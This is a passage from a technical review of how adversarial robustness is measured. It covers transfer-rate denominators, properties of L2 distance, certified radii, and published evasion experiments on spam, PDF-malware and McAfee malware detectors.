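Some papers use other denominators. To separate failures caused by the attack from errors that a detector makes anyway, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, divide by the number of inputs that the target classified correctly before the attack, whether or not the altered version fooled the surrogate. Calculating this rate requires a full breakdown of the inputs, not just the totals given so far. The breakdown below is consistent with those totals.

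| Fools the surrogate? | Right before the attack | Files | Target misses after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Both models | 700 | 270 |
| Yes | Target only | 10 | 0 |
| Yes | Not the target | 90 | 90 |
| No | Both models | 190 | 30 |
| No | Surrogate only | 10 | 10 |

The target classified 900 files correctly before the attack and now misses 300 of them, so the rate is 33.3%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula for the overall rate but applies it only to inputs that every model in the comparison classified correctly before the attack. Here that leaves 890 files, and the rate is 300 / 890 = 33.7%. Every pair of models then has the same denominator, but adding one weak model removes inputs for all the others.

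The choice of formula can also change which of two attacks appears to transfer better. Li and colleagues built attacks on models trained in the ordinary, centralised way and used them against federated models, which many users' devices train together without pooling their data. The overall rates below are one minus the transfer accuracies they list.

| Data set | Target's clean accuracy | Overall rate | Clean conditional rate |
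| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 75.7% | 71.9% |
| ImageNet200 | 55% | 77.3% | 54.0% |

The attack transferred slightly better on ImageNet200 when measured by the overall rate, but far better on CIFAR-10 when measured by the clean conditional rate. The difference comes mostly from clean accuracy, since the ImageNet200 target misclassified about 45% of the unaltered images. The L∞ budgets also differed (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet200), so neither rate shows which data set is more vulnerable to attacks of equal strength.

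### The case against the joint rate

The joint rate is the product of the clean conditional rate and the share of inputs that qualify for it:

#(C ∩ S ∩ T) / N = [#(C ∩ S ∩ T) / #(C ∩ S)] × [#(C ∩ S) / N]

In the example, the joint rate is 0.386 × 0.7 = 0.27. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny objects that the second factor depends on the accuracy of the two models and on how well the attack works on the surrogate, so the joint rate does not measure transfer alone. If a weaker attack left only 350 qualifying inputs and 135 of them fooled the target, the joint rate would fall to 13.5%, while the clean conditional rate would still be 38.6%.

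The objection matters for the thesis's own experiments, which limit how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes. Tighter limits made individual networks harder to fool but raised the transfer rate between them. A joint rate could have hidden this rise, because fewer examples fool a more robust surrogate, which lowers the joint rate.

*TRS* shows the same dependence in its lower bound on the joint rate for targeted attacks. The bound starts with the probability that the attack works on the surrogate and subtracts both models' ordinary error rates. The remaining terms cover the size of the change and how similarly the two models respond to it. Still, the joint rate suits a paper about groups of models, because an attacker who wants to fool a group needs inputs on which several members fail together, and the joint rate is the share of all inputs on which this happens.

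Conditioning also has a weakness, because the inputs in the denominator depend partly on the attack. Suppose a second attack fools the surrogate on only 100 of the 1,000 files, and 60 of those also fool the target. Its conditional rate is higher than the original attack's (60% versus 45%), but it fools both models on far fewer files (60 versus 360). The 100 files may be the easiest to disguise from any detector. A conditional rate is therefore hard to interpret without the attack's success rate on the surrogate.

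### What an operator and an attacker would count

For someone who runs the target detector, the overall rate is closest to the actual damage. Of the 1,000 malicious files, 400 get through, and the 40 that did not fool the surrogate matter as much to the operator as the 360 that did. Subtracting the overall rate from one at each budget also gives the detection rate under transferred attacks, which can be plotted as a security evaluation curve.

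The drawback of this measure is that it includes the 100 files that the target missed before the attack. The simplest remedy is to report the miss rate both before the attack (10%) and after it (40%). The difference of 30 percentage points is a net effect, because an alteration can also make the target flag a file that it used to miss.

An attacker who owns a surrogate can test each altered file on it and submit only the files that fool it. In the example, these files succeed against the target 45% of the time, which is the conditional rate. The clean conditional rate is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether two models share weaknesses beyond their ordinary mistakes than to an attacker, who generally doesn't know which originals the target detects.

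### Rates relative to a direct attack

A low transfer rate can mean that the surrogate was a poor guide to the target or that the target is hard to fool with any attack. Some measures try to separate these two causes. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, describes transfer as the success rate on the new model compared with the success rate on the source model. If the comparison is a ratio, the example gives 400 / 800 = 50%. This ratio shows how much of the attack's success carries over to the new model, but it does not correct for the target's robustness.

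Wang and colleagues divide by the success rate of a white-box attack on the target instead:

normalised transfer rate = transferred success rate / white-box success rate on the target

They intend the ratio for comparing targets that differ in robustness, and it can mislead when used to compare attacks. In one of their experiments, they built adversarial examples on a robust version of the image classifier Swin-B and tested them on a robust version of another classifier, ViT-B. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the gradient while staying within the perturbation budget, and OPS, an attack designed to transfer, did almost equally well.

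| Attack | Transferred success | White-box success on ViT-B | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 13.6% | 42.0% | 32% |
| OPS | 13.8% | 17.4% | 79% |

OPS has the higher ratio only because it is much worse at attacking ViT-B directly. A comparison of attacks should use the same denominator for all of them, such as the success rate of the strongest available white-box attack.

Gu and colleagues describe measures that go beyond counting errors. One is the rank of the true class among the target's outputs after an untargeted attack. Unlike an error rate, it distinguishes an image whose true class falls to second place from one whose true class falls to five-hundredth. Another is the ratio of how far the target's output moves under the surrogate's perturbation to how far it moves under a perturbation built on the target itself. If the output moves by 0.3 in the first case and 0.6 in the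 second, the ratio is 0.5. A related measure records whether the two models' outputs move in consistent directions. These measures can detect partial transfer that causes no error, but they require the target's scores as well as its predicted labels.

### Untargeted and targeted transfer

All the formulas so far are for untargeted attacks, which succeed when the model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model outputs the wrong label that the attacker chose. Suppose the attacker wants a picture of a dog to be classified as a cat, but while the surrogate classifies it as a cat, the target classifies it as a fox. The example has transferred in the untargeted sense but not in the targeted sense. Because every targeted success is also an untargeted success, the overall targeted rate can never exceed the overall untargeted rate for the same altered inputs.

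To adapt the formulas to targeted attacks, an evaluator replaces "gets the altered input wrong" with "gives the altered input the chosen label" in the definitions of S and T. *TRS* and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny both do this and still require both models to classify the original input correctly. Gu and colleagues require the surrogate to have classified the original correctly only in their targeted definition, and neither their targeted nor their untargeted definition refers to the target's prediction before the attack.

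The transfer rate depends heavily on whether the attack is targeted or untargeted. Wang and colleagues built OPS examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 image classifier and tested them on three other ordinary classifiers. With an L∞ budget of 16/255, the average transfer rate was 71.9% for untargeted attacks and 11.7% for targeted ones. With a budget of 4/255, the rates were 14.3% and 0.3%. The attack succeeded on the ResNet-50 surrogate at least 95% of the time in all four settings, so the low transfer rates do not come from a failure to build adversarial examples.

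Wang and colleagues prefer small budgets and targeted goals because a large change may damage the image so much that any model would struggle, even if the models share no weaknesses. The concern is reasonable, but size alone cannot explain the 71.9%, because PGD examples built on the same surrogate under the same 16/255 limit fooled the other classifiers only 6.2% of the time.

Targeted and untargeted transfer rates are the same for a malware detector with only two possible answers, because the only way to misclassify malware is to label it harmless. Comparing a transfer rate between malware detectors with a targeted rate between classifiers of a thousand kinds of object is therefore misleading, even if both papers use the same formula.

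The word "targeted" can also refer to the model under attack. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, the targeted success rate measures how well an attack pushes one model towards a chosen class while leaving other models unaffected, so transfer to other models counts against the attack.

### Why the direction matters

The transfer rate from model A to model B generally differs from the rate from B to A. Suppose every input lies 1 unit from A's decision boundary and 2 units from B's, in the same direction. A minimum-norm attack on B moves each input slightly more than 2 units, which also takes it across A's boundary, so the rate from B to A is 100%. A minimum-norm attack on A moves each input slightly more than 1 unit and never reaches B's boundary, so the rate from A to B is 0%.

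The result of a fixed-budget attack that uses its whole budget depends on the attack strength. At ε = 2.5, the examples transfer fully in both directions. At ε = 1.5, an attack built on B never fools B, but it still pushes every input across A's boundary. The overall transfer rate from B to A is then 100%, while the conditional rate is undefined because its denominator, the number of examples that fool the surrogate, is zero.

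Wang and colleagues measured transfer between an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. PGD examples built on the ordinary network fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time, while examples built on the robust network fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. In a test on 500 images, these rates correspond to 2 and 28 images. The robust network is also harder to fool directly. A white-box attack succeeded on it 32.2% of the time, compared with 100% for the ordinary network. Dividing each transfer rate by the white-box success rate on the target network gives normalised rates of 1.2% and 5.6%, so robustness to direct attack explains only part of the gap.

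Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other between models with equal clean accuracy. Li and colleagues stopped training both CIFAR-10 networks at about 90% accuracy. The clean conditional rate was 97.7% from the federated network to the centralised one and 71.9% in the other direction. A symmetric measure of similarity, such as the angle between the models' gradients, therefore cannot determine the transfer rate by itself.

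Predicting which kinds of model make better surrogates is harder. Mamede and colleagues measured transfer in both directions for every pair among 60 deepfake detectors and looked for consistent asymmetries between groups, such as two families of architecture. None of their six tests was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, but some of the estimates were very uncertain. Under one attack, adversarial examples transferred 6 percentage points better from detectors first trained to recognise faces to detectors first trained on general photographs than in the reverse direction. The 95% interval was −1.3 to 13.2, so a substantial asymmetry between these groups remains possible.

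### A property of three things

Mamede and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on the combination of surrogate, attack and target, not on the attack or target alone. Wang and colleagues show how much each of the three can matter. Their attacks are all untargeted, with an L∞ budget of 16/255.

| Attack | Surrogate | Target | Transfer rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | 8.8% |
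| OPS | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | 83.4% |
| PGD | Robust Swin-B | ConvNeXt-B | 68.0% |
| PGD | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | 3.0% |

Each of the last three rows changes one item from the first row. A reader who saw only the first row might call ConvNeXt-B resistant to transferred attacks.

Even naming the surrogate's architecture is not specific enough. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared surrogates that differed only in their random initial weights. Their results often appeared to agree on which examples transfer, largely because many examples built on either surrogate fooled no target. When those examples were excluded, agreement fell to 27% for untargeted attacks and 14% for targeted ones. These figures measure agreement on individual examples, so the average transfer rates of two such surrogates could still be close.

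An attacker may also have several surrogates. Suppose examples from each of three surrogates fool the target on 20% of inputs. The average rate is 20%, but the share of inputs on which at least one of the three examples works can be anything from 20% to 60%, depending on how much the successes overlap. Mamede and colleagues call this share the "oracle" rate. An attacker would need several tries or some way of knowing which example will work to reach it, so it is an upper limit for their pool of surrogates. Single surrogates averaged 7% under one attack and 20% under another, while the pooled rate was 64%, even without surrogates that shared the target's architecture or had its complete set of manipulated training images. *TRS* also counts the best of 18 attempts per input when it tests its defence against transferred attacks.

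### What a reported rate has to state

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) traces the difficulty of comparing attacks to incompatible success criteria, inconsistent implementations and unequal computing budgets. Transfer adds a second model, so a transfer rate needs more information than a white-box success rate:

- The denominator, preferably with the counts behind it. A breakdown like the five-row table above lets a reader calculate the overall, conditional, clean conditional and joint rates. Counts also show the sampling error: 270 out of 700 has a 95% margin of about 3.6 percentage points.
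- The attacker's goal and, for targeted attacks, how the evaluator chose the wrong class. Some classes are closer to the true one than others.
- The norm, the budget and the distances that the examples actually reached. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical imaging models, found only weak correlations between success rate and L2 distance, and notes that attacks with the same success rate may differ widely in the size of their changes.
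- The attack's implementation, its number of steps and restarts, and its success rate on the surrogate.
- The surrogate's architecture, its training data, any earlier training on another task, and the number of training runs. With several surrogates, the report should also say whether the figure is an average or counts the best attempt for each input.
- The target's clean accuracy and any defence it uses. For a detector, this includes the threshold and the false positive rate. Mamede and colleagues, for example, did not fix the false positive rate, but chose each detector's threshold to maximise the average of its detection rate and the share of real images it passes.

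## Mathematical properties of L2 distance as a measure

Detection rates and transfer rates count inputs, whereas the L2 distance measures how far an altered input has moved. For an input x with d features and its altered version x′, it is

‖x′ − x‖₂ = √[(x′₁ − x₁)² + (x′₂ − x₂)² + … + (x′_d − x_d)²]

Anyone can compute the L2 distance between two inputs exactly, but the average over many inputs is harder to interpret when an evaluator reports it as a classifier's robustness.

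### The distance to a linear boundary

The formula given earlier for the distance to a linear boundary takes only a few steps to derive for L2. Let f(x) = w·x + b be the score minus the threshold, where w·x is the weighted sum of the features. The decision boundary is where f(x) = 0, and a change r to the input moves f by w·r. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·r is never larger in size than ‖w‖₂ × ‖r‖₂. A change that brings f from f(x) to zero must therefore satisfy

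‖r‖₂ ≥ |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂

The change r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂² reaches the boundary with the smallest possible L2 distance because it moves every feature in proportion to its weight. For the original malware in the toy example, which lies 0.57 from the boundary, this change is (−0.39, −0.26, +0.26, +0.19). It can't be made to a real program, which cannot make 0.39 fewer API calls. The attack that added two whole calls had an L2 distance of 1.41.

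Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by ten leaves the distance unchanged, because f(x) and ‖w‖₂ both grow tenfold. This is an advantage over confidence scores, which can change under the same scaling even though every classification stays the same.

The formula also explains why random noise is a weak test. A random change of length η spreads over all d features, so its component along w is typically only about η/√d. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, prove that linear classifiers tolerate random changes larger than the smallest adversarial one by a factor proportional to √d. They measured the length at which 1% of random changes alter the verdict, which by a normal approximation should be √d/2.33 times the adversarial distance. For a linear classifier that separates handwritten fours from fives (784 pixels),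 the predicted factor is 12, and the measured distances were 0.97 for random changes and 0.08 for adversarial ones. For one that separates aeroplanes from cars (3,072 values), the predicted factor is 24, and the measured distances were 0.94 and 0.04.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, but some attacks use the linear formula as a local approximation. The FAB attack from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses the gradient to approximate the boundary near the current point as flat. It then steps towards that flat boundary while staying close to the original input. Once it has crossed the real boundary, it moves a tenth of the way back to the original and repeats these steps.

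### Feature scaling

L2 distance gives a one-unit change the same weight in every feature. For images, where all the features are colour values, changing the units only multiplies every distance by a constant. A distance of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 is 127.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. Many ImageNet classifiers also divide each colour channel by its standard deviation, about 0.225, so distances measured after that step are about 4.4 times as large.

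When features have different units, the choice of scale can change which detector appears more robust by L2 distance. Suppose detector A uses only the first feature and detector B uses only the second. If a file lies 1 unit from A's boundary and 2 units from B's, B appears more robust. If the evaluator then records the first feature in units a tenth as large, the distance to A's boundary becomes 10 and the distance to B's stays at 2, so A appears more robust even though both detectors classify every file as before.

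Malware features such as file sizes and call counts have no natural common unit. Scaling each feature to lie between 0 and 1, as Huang and colleagues do, is a convention that allows distances to be computed, but not compared across data sets. If an evaluator divides each count by the largest one in the training data, and that maximum comes from a single program that makes 10,000 calls, adding 100 calls changes the feature by only 0.01.

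### The number of features

For any change r to an input with d features, Fawzi and colleagues use the inequality

‖r‖∞ ≤ ‖r‖₂ ≤ √d × ‖r‖∞

The left side is an equality when only one feature changes, and the right side is an equality when all features change by the same amount. The same L2 distance therefore allows a much smaller change per feature when there are more features. The table uses colour values from 0 to 1 and the common ImageNet size of 224 × 224 pixels.

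| Data set | Number of values | √d | L2 distance of 0.5, spread evenly | Largest L2 distance within an L∞ budget of 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 28 | 4.6/255 per value | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 2.3/255 per value | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 388 | 0.33/255 per value | 12.2 |

An ImageNet input has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so its L2 budget has to be seven times as large to allow the same uniform change to every value. A budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 3.5 on ImageNet.

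The budget allows an average change of at most 2.3/255. An attacker could instead use the whole budget to change one colour value by 127.5/255, and the L2 distance would be the same. Agarwal, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *An Explainable Adversarial Robustness Metric for Deep Learning Neural Networks*, object that the distance can stay very small even when an attack makes many small changes throughout an image.

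The inequality also converts guarantees. On CIFAR-10, an L2 guarantee covers every L∞ change of up to 8/255 only if its radius is at least 1.74. This is a much stronger requirement than withstanding the L∞ changes alone, because the L2 ball of that radius contains the whole L∞ cube and much more. Fawzi and colleagues suggest comparing the norms at equal volume, which in high dimensions means an L2 radius of about 0.48 × √d times the L∞ budget, or 0.84 for 8/255 on CIFAR-10. But equal volume does not make two attackers equally strong, because an attacker looks for the worst point in the region, and the corners of the cube still lie 1.74 from the centre. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that the right norm depends on the application.

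### Dividing by √d or by the size of the input

A common correction for the number of features, d, is to divide the L2 distance by √d, which gives the root-mean-square change per feature. This works well when someone enlarges an image by turning each pixel into a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels. The L2 distance of the same visible change and √d both double, so the normalised distance stays the same. The correction fails if someone adds a black border that the classifier ignores. Tripling the width and height this way multiplies d by nine, so the normalised distance falls to a third, although the classifier is exactly as easy to fool as before.

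Another correction divides the distance by the size of the input, ‖x‖₂. Fawzi and colleagues report a ratio of about 0.003 for two large ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19. The ratio depends on how the data represent brightness. If white is 1 and black is 0, an image of a digit with 100 white pixels and 684 black background pixels has a norm of 10, so a change of length 1 is 10% of the input. In the negative of that image, the norm is 26.2 and the same change is 3.8%.

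Neither correction accounts for features with different units, or for whether a change is concentrated in a few features or spread across many. They also don't show whether people would notice the change, or whether a program could include it and still work.

For some comparisons, it is more useful to express adversarial distance as a fraction of the distance between the classes. Fawzi and colleagues scale all images to length 1 and calculate the average distance from each training image to the nearest one of the other class. It is 0.72 for fours and fives, and 0.39 for aeroplanes and cars. The linear classifiers' adversarial distances of 0.08 and 0.04 differ by a factor of two, but they are 11% and 10% of the distance between the classes, so the two classifiers are about equally fragile on this measure.

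The task can limit the distance. If a linear classifier makes no errors on two equally common classes, the average distance from the data points to its boundary cannot exceed half the distance between the class means. Fawzi and colleagues put this limit at 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the aeroplanes and cars. A small average distance on the aeroplanes and cars may therefore result more from the limits of linear classifiers than from the training of this one.

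### Averages that leave out failures

Attacks often fail on some inputs, and averaging the distance over only the successes can make a weak attack look strong. Suppose attack A succeeds on all 100 inputs, with a distance of 0.5 on half and 1.5 on the rest. Attack B succeeds only on the easier 50 and needs a distance of 0.6 on each.

| Summary | Attack A | Attack B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 100% | 50% |
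| Mean over the attack's own successes | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Median over the attack's own successes | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Mean over inputs on which both succeed | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Mean with failures counted as infinite | 1.0 | infinite |
| Median with failures counted as infinite | 1.0 | infinite |

Attack A finds a smaller change than attack B on every input, yet B has the lower mean and median because these are calculated only over its successes, which exclude the difficult inputs. Using the median helps only if the failures are included in the calculation.

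The mean L2 distance over successful attacks can understate how large a change an attack needs, because it leaves out the failures. In tests by Croce and Hein on an MNIST network trained to resist L∞ attacks, this mean was 1.76 for the attack by Carlini and Wagner (C&W), about 1.6 times the 1.12 for FAB. At a distance of 3, the network still classified 46.8% of the images correctly under C&W and none under FAB with 100 restarts. The C&W accuracies at the five tested distances imply a mean of at least 2.1 over all inputs, even if every remaining image had been fooled just beyond 3.

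Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, use the median over all tested inputs and give no score when an attack succeeds too rarely. This median does not reflect how the attack performs on the harder half of the inputs. In MNIST tests by Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, FAB with 100 steps had a median L2 distance of 2.10 and a success rate of 83%. Their own attack, ALMA, had a median of 2.38 and a success rate of 99.7% with the same number of steps. These figures are geometric means over four networks. FAB did better on typical inputs and ALMA on difficult ones, which is a reason to combine attacks as Schott and colleagues did.

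An attack can also avoid infinite distances by starting from an image that the model assigns to another class. The attack by Brendel and colleagues starts from the closest such image available, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original. The distance from the original to the starting image is a finite upper bound on the minimum adversarial distance, even if the attack never improves on it.

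A similar selection error can affect comparisons between models. The three robust CIFAR-10 networks in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) classify 8,706, 8,174 and 9,006 of the 10,000 test images correctly. If an evaluator averages only over correctly classified images, each network's mean distance covers a different set, and misclassifying images near the boundary can raise a network's mean. The area under the security evaluation curve avoids this because it counts misclassified images as zeros. An evaluator can also compare distances on the images that all the networks classify correctly and report clean accuracy separately.

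### A strong attack or a weak model

Even with every input included, a small distance can mean either that the attack searched well or that the model is easy to fool. Brendel and colleagues tested several attacks on the same MNIST networks, and the table gives median L2 distances for three of the networks. Decoupling direction and norm (DDN) is a faster alternative to C&W. Defensive distillation is an early defence that other researchers had already broken.

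| Attack | Adversarially trained network | Network with a provable defence | Defensive distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C&W | 3.24 | 2.78 | 1.09 |
| DDN | 1.59 | 1.95 | 1.07 |
| Brendel and colleagues | 1.15 | 1.62 | 1.07 |

Each column covers one model, so the differences within it come from the attacks. The adversarially trained network appears almost three times as robust under C&W as under the strongest attack. Differences within a row may come from the models or from how well the attack works on each one. An evaluator who used only C&W would rank the adversarially trained network above the provable defence, while the other two attacks reverse the order.

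The bottom row is the best available estimate, but a new attack might lower 1.62 to below 1.15 and reverse the order again. Agreement between attacks, as in the last column, is reassuring only if the attacks do not share a weakness.

Croce and Hein give an extreme example of a failed attack. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, projected gradient descent left a CIFAR-10 network with 90.2% robust accuracy because the network's outputs were so large that the gradient vanished in floating-point arithmetic. When they divided the outputs by a million, which changes neither the predictions nor any input's distance to the decision boundary, the same attack lowered robust accuracy to 12.9%. A larger step size lowered it further to 2.5%, and FAB reached 0.3% at the same budget without rescaling.

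### Certified radii

Separating the model from the attack requires a bound from the other side. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) calls the true smallest distance the robustness radius. A certificate is a proven lower bound on it, so for every input

certified radius ≤ true smallest distance ≤ distance found by an attack

One way to obtain a certificate is to bound how fast the score f can change. If f changes by at most K per unit of L2 distance, K is an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, and no perturbation of x shorter than |f(x)|/K can bring the score to zero. For a linear classifier with weights w, K can be ‖w‖₂, and the certificate then equals the exact distance from x to the decision boundary.

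Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a neural network's layers gives a valid K, but often one much larger than the best constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first feature and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the best constant is 1. The certified radius is then only a quarter of what the best constant would give. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduces this loss by building networks from orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths and so keep the product at 1.

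Their best CIFAR-10 network has 92.7% clean accuracy. It is provably correct on 81.7% of images at an L2 radius of 36/255 (0.14), 68.6% at 72/255 (0.28) and 55.8% at 108/255 (0.42). On ImageNet, they certify 41.2% of images at 0.14 and 22.4% at 1.0, but these two points come from separately trained networks and do not belong to one curve. By the conversion between norms, the ImageNet radius of 1.0 covers all L∞ changes only up to 0.66/255, while the smaller CIFAR-10 radius of 0.42 covers them up to 1.9/255.

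For randomised smoothing, the certified radius comes from the model's answers on noisy copies of the input and holds only with high probability. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses the standard formula

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_lower)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p_lower is a lower confidence bound on the probability that the classifier assigns the winning class to a noisy copy. Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25 and p_lower = 0.9, the radius is 0.32. If p_lower is below 0.5, the classifier abstains.

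The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. The paper's CIFAR-10 settings are 10,000 copies and an error probability of 0.001. With these settings, p_lower cannot exceed 0.9993 even if the model assigns every copy the same class, so no radius can exceed 0.80. With 1,000 copies, the largest possible radius is 0.62. A small certified radius can therefore result from a weak model, a loose proof or too few samples, just as a large attack distance can result from a robust model or a poor attack.

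Certified radii can provide the lower bound on accuracy needed to prove that one network is more robust than another. Croce and Hein's attacks left an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with at most 8.0% accuracy at an L2 distance of 0.4. The network by Hu and colleagues is provably correct on 55.8% of images at 0.42, so it is more robust at that distance, and no future attack can change this. Its advantage over Croce and Hein's L∞-trained network is less certain. That network had at most 64.4% accuracy at 0.25, compared with a certified 68.6% at 0.28 for the network by Hu and colleagues, but the 4.2-point gap is no larger than the 95% sampling margin for the 500 images attacked.

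## Experiments on single detectors

Many early security evaluation curves describe spam filters and malware detectors, where attack strength is the number of words or other items the attacker adds or alters.

### Early curves for PDF files and spam

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) describes attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors count how often each of about 100 keywords, such as /PageLayout, occurs in a file. Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so the attack could only add keywords, at most 50. The curves show the share of malicious files that a detector misses at a false positive rate of 0.5%, so they rise where a detection curve falls. Each test set held only about 250 harmless files, so a rate of 0.5% corresponds to roughly one file, and a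 single odd PDF could move the threshold.

Adding five to ten keywords to a file was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary and the widest possible margin. Adding a given keyword changes a linear classifier's score in the same way for every file, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually /Linearized. SVMs with curved boundaries took more added keywords to evade, and neural networks appeared far more robust than either kind of SVM.

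The neural networks appeared robust only because the attack stalled. It followed the gradient of the score g, which these networks map into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function whose slope is g(1 − g). The slope is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only 0.0001 at 0.9999, so on most malicious files the attack stopped after a few steps because further steps barely changed the score. The researchers then added a term that rewards resemblance to known harmless files, which gives the attack a direction to follow where the score is flat. With this term, the attack evaded the neural networks much more often but became less effective against linear SVMs, because it took a less direct path. An evaluator who ran only one of the two versions would have underestimated the attack on some of the detectors.

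Biggio, Corona and colleagues also built attacks on surrogates trained on only 100 files, labelled by the target. These attacks succeeded almost as often as those built on the target itself. The 100 files came from the same test set as the attacked files, which may have helped the attacks a little.

The measured curves for spam filters in the framework paper by Biggio, Fumera and Roli are the true ones for its threat model, because the best attack can be computed exactly instead of approximated by search. Each filter scores an email by adding up the weights of the listed words it contains, and the attacker may insert or disguise any word. An attacker who can change n words lowers the score the most by going through the words in decreasing order of absolute weight and making the first n changes that lower it.

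The eight filters were linear SVMs and logistic regression models, each type trained with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. They were trained on 10,000 emails and tested on the next 10,000 to arrive. All eight stopped detecting any spam after 30 to 50 words were changed. Logistic regression with 20,000 words performed best however many words were changed. The vertical axis of the security evaluation curve is in effect the average detection rate over false positive rates from 0 to 10%, so an operator who tolerates a false positive rate of only 0.1% can't read the relevant detection rate from it.

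The other two cases in that paper apply the idea of attack strength more broadly. One is a system that checks a person's face and fingerprint together. At a threshold that accepts 90% of genuine users, it normally accepts 0.1% of impostors. Biggio, Fumera and Roli simulated a perfect copy of one trait by giving the impostor a genuine user's matching score. The system then accepted 10% of impostors with a copied face and about 70% with a copied fingerprint. These are single worst-case points, and the researchers concede that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic.

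The remaining experiment tests a network intrusion detector against poisoning instead of evasion, so the horizontal axis shows the share of malicious packets in the training data. One setting performed slightly better without an attack but fell behind a second once that share reached about 1%. The second setting barely deteriorated until the share passed 30%.

Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, tested whether a better choice of features makes a detector harder to evade, with the false positive rate fixed at 1%. Ordinary feature selection keeps the features that give the highest accuracy. Their method also favors features that raise the average number of changes needed for evasion, which equals the area under the security evaluation curve. On spam filters that used 100 to 400 words, the two methods did about equally well without an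 attack, and the new one was significantly better at every attack strength. An attacker who could change 20 words and had only a surrogate trained on 500 emails could still get almost any spam email past the filter. On PDF malware, the results varied so much between repetitions that few of the differences were significant when the attacker knew the detector fully.

Across 200 linear classifiers, how evenly the weights were spread had almost no correlation with the number of changes that evasion required. Earlier work had proposed judging a linear classifier by this evenness, on the theory that an attacker has to change more features when the weights are more even. An evaluator would have to run the attack to find out how many changes evasion requires.

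### The McAfee detector under attack

Huang and colleagues applied all three measurements to one detector. They attacked 28,874 malicious files from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus programs. The detector's training data came from McAfee's collection.

The attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), calculates how much a small increase in each of the 491 features would raise the network's confidence that the file is harmless. It increases the most effective feature by a fixed amount and repeats the calculation, changing at most a set number of features. Attack strength depends on this number and on the size of each increase. One white-box curve varies the number from 0 to 14 with increases of 0.1, and the other varies the size from 0 to 0.15 with the number held at 12. The detection rate drops steeply along both curves.

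| Attack | What the surrogate sees | Features changed | Detection rate | Reported transfer rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White-box | No surrogate | 12 | 0.099 | – |
| Grey-box | The same scaled call counts as the target | 2 | 0.147 | 0.853 |
| Grey-box | Only whether each call occurs | Not stated | 0.695 | 0.305 |

At the white-box point, 26,015 of the 28,874 files evade the detector. In the first grey-box experiment, 24,630 do.

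Huang and colleagues conclude that the grey-box attack is less effective because the attacker knows less. That is plausible, since a white-box attacker could always use a surrogate too, but 0.099 and 0.147 do not show it, because the white-box attack changed six times as many features. If anything, it is striking how much the grey-box attack achieved by changing only two. A fair comparison would read both curves at the same number of changed features and the same size of increase.

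Results for the surrogate that uses only whether a call occurs show that the attacker's knowledge of the features matters. Adding API calls sharply lowered this surrogate's detection rate but affected the target much less, probably because one added call flips a yes-or-no feature but may change a scaled count only slightly. No attack strength is stated for the 0.695, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference from 0.147 comes from the features.

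### Malware that the detector already missed

The transfer rates in the table are overall rates, which include malware that the detector missed before the attack. In the test of defences, the undefended detector missed 11.7% of unaltered malware. If it missed the same share of the 28,874 files, and if those files stayed undetected after the attack, the share of detected files that the attack hid would be

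(0.883 − 0.147) / 0.883 = 83%

for the first surrogate, and

(0.883 − 0.695) / 0.883 = 21%

for the surrogate with yes-or-no features. The correction hardly changes the first rate but removes almost a third of the second. Baseline errors matter most when an attack transfers poorly, and a researcher who wants to show that a surrogate is useless has the most reason to subtract them.

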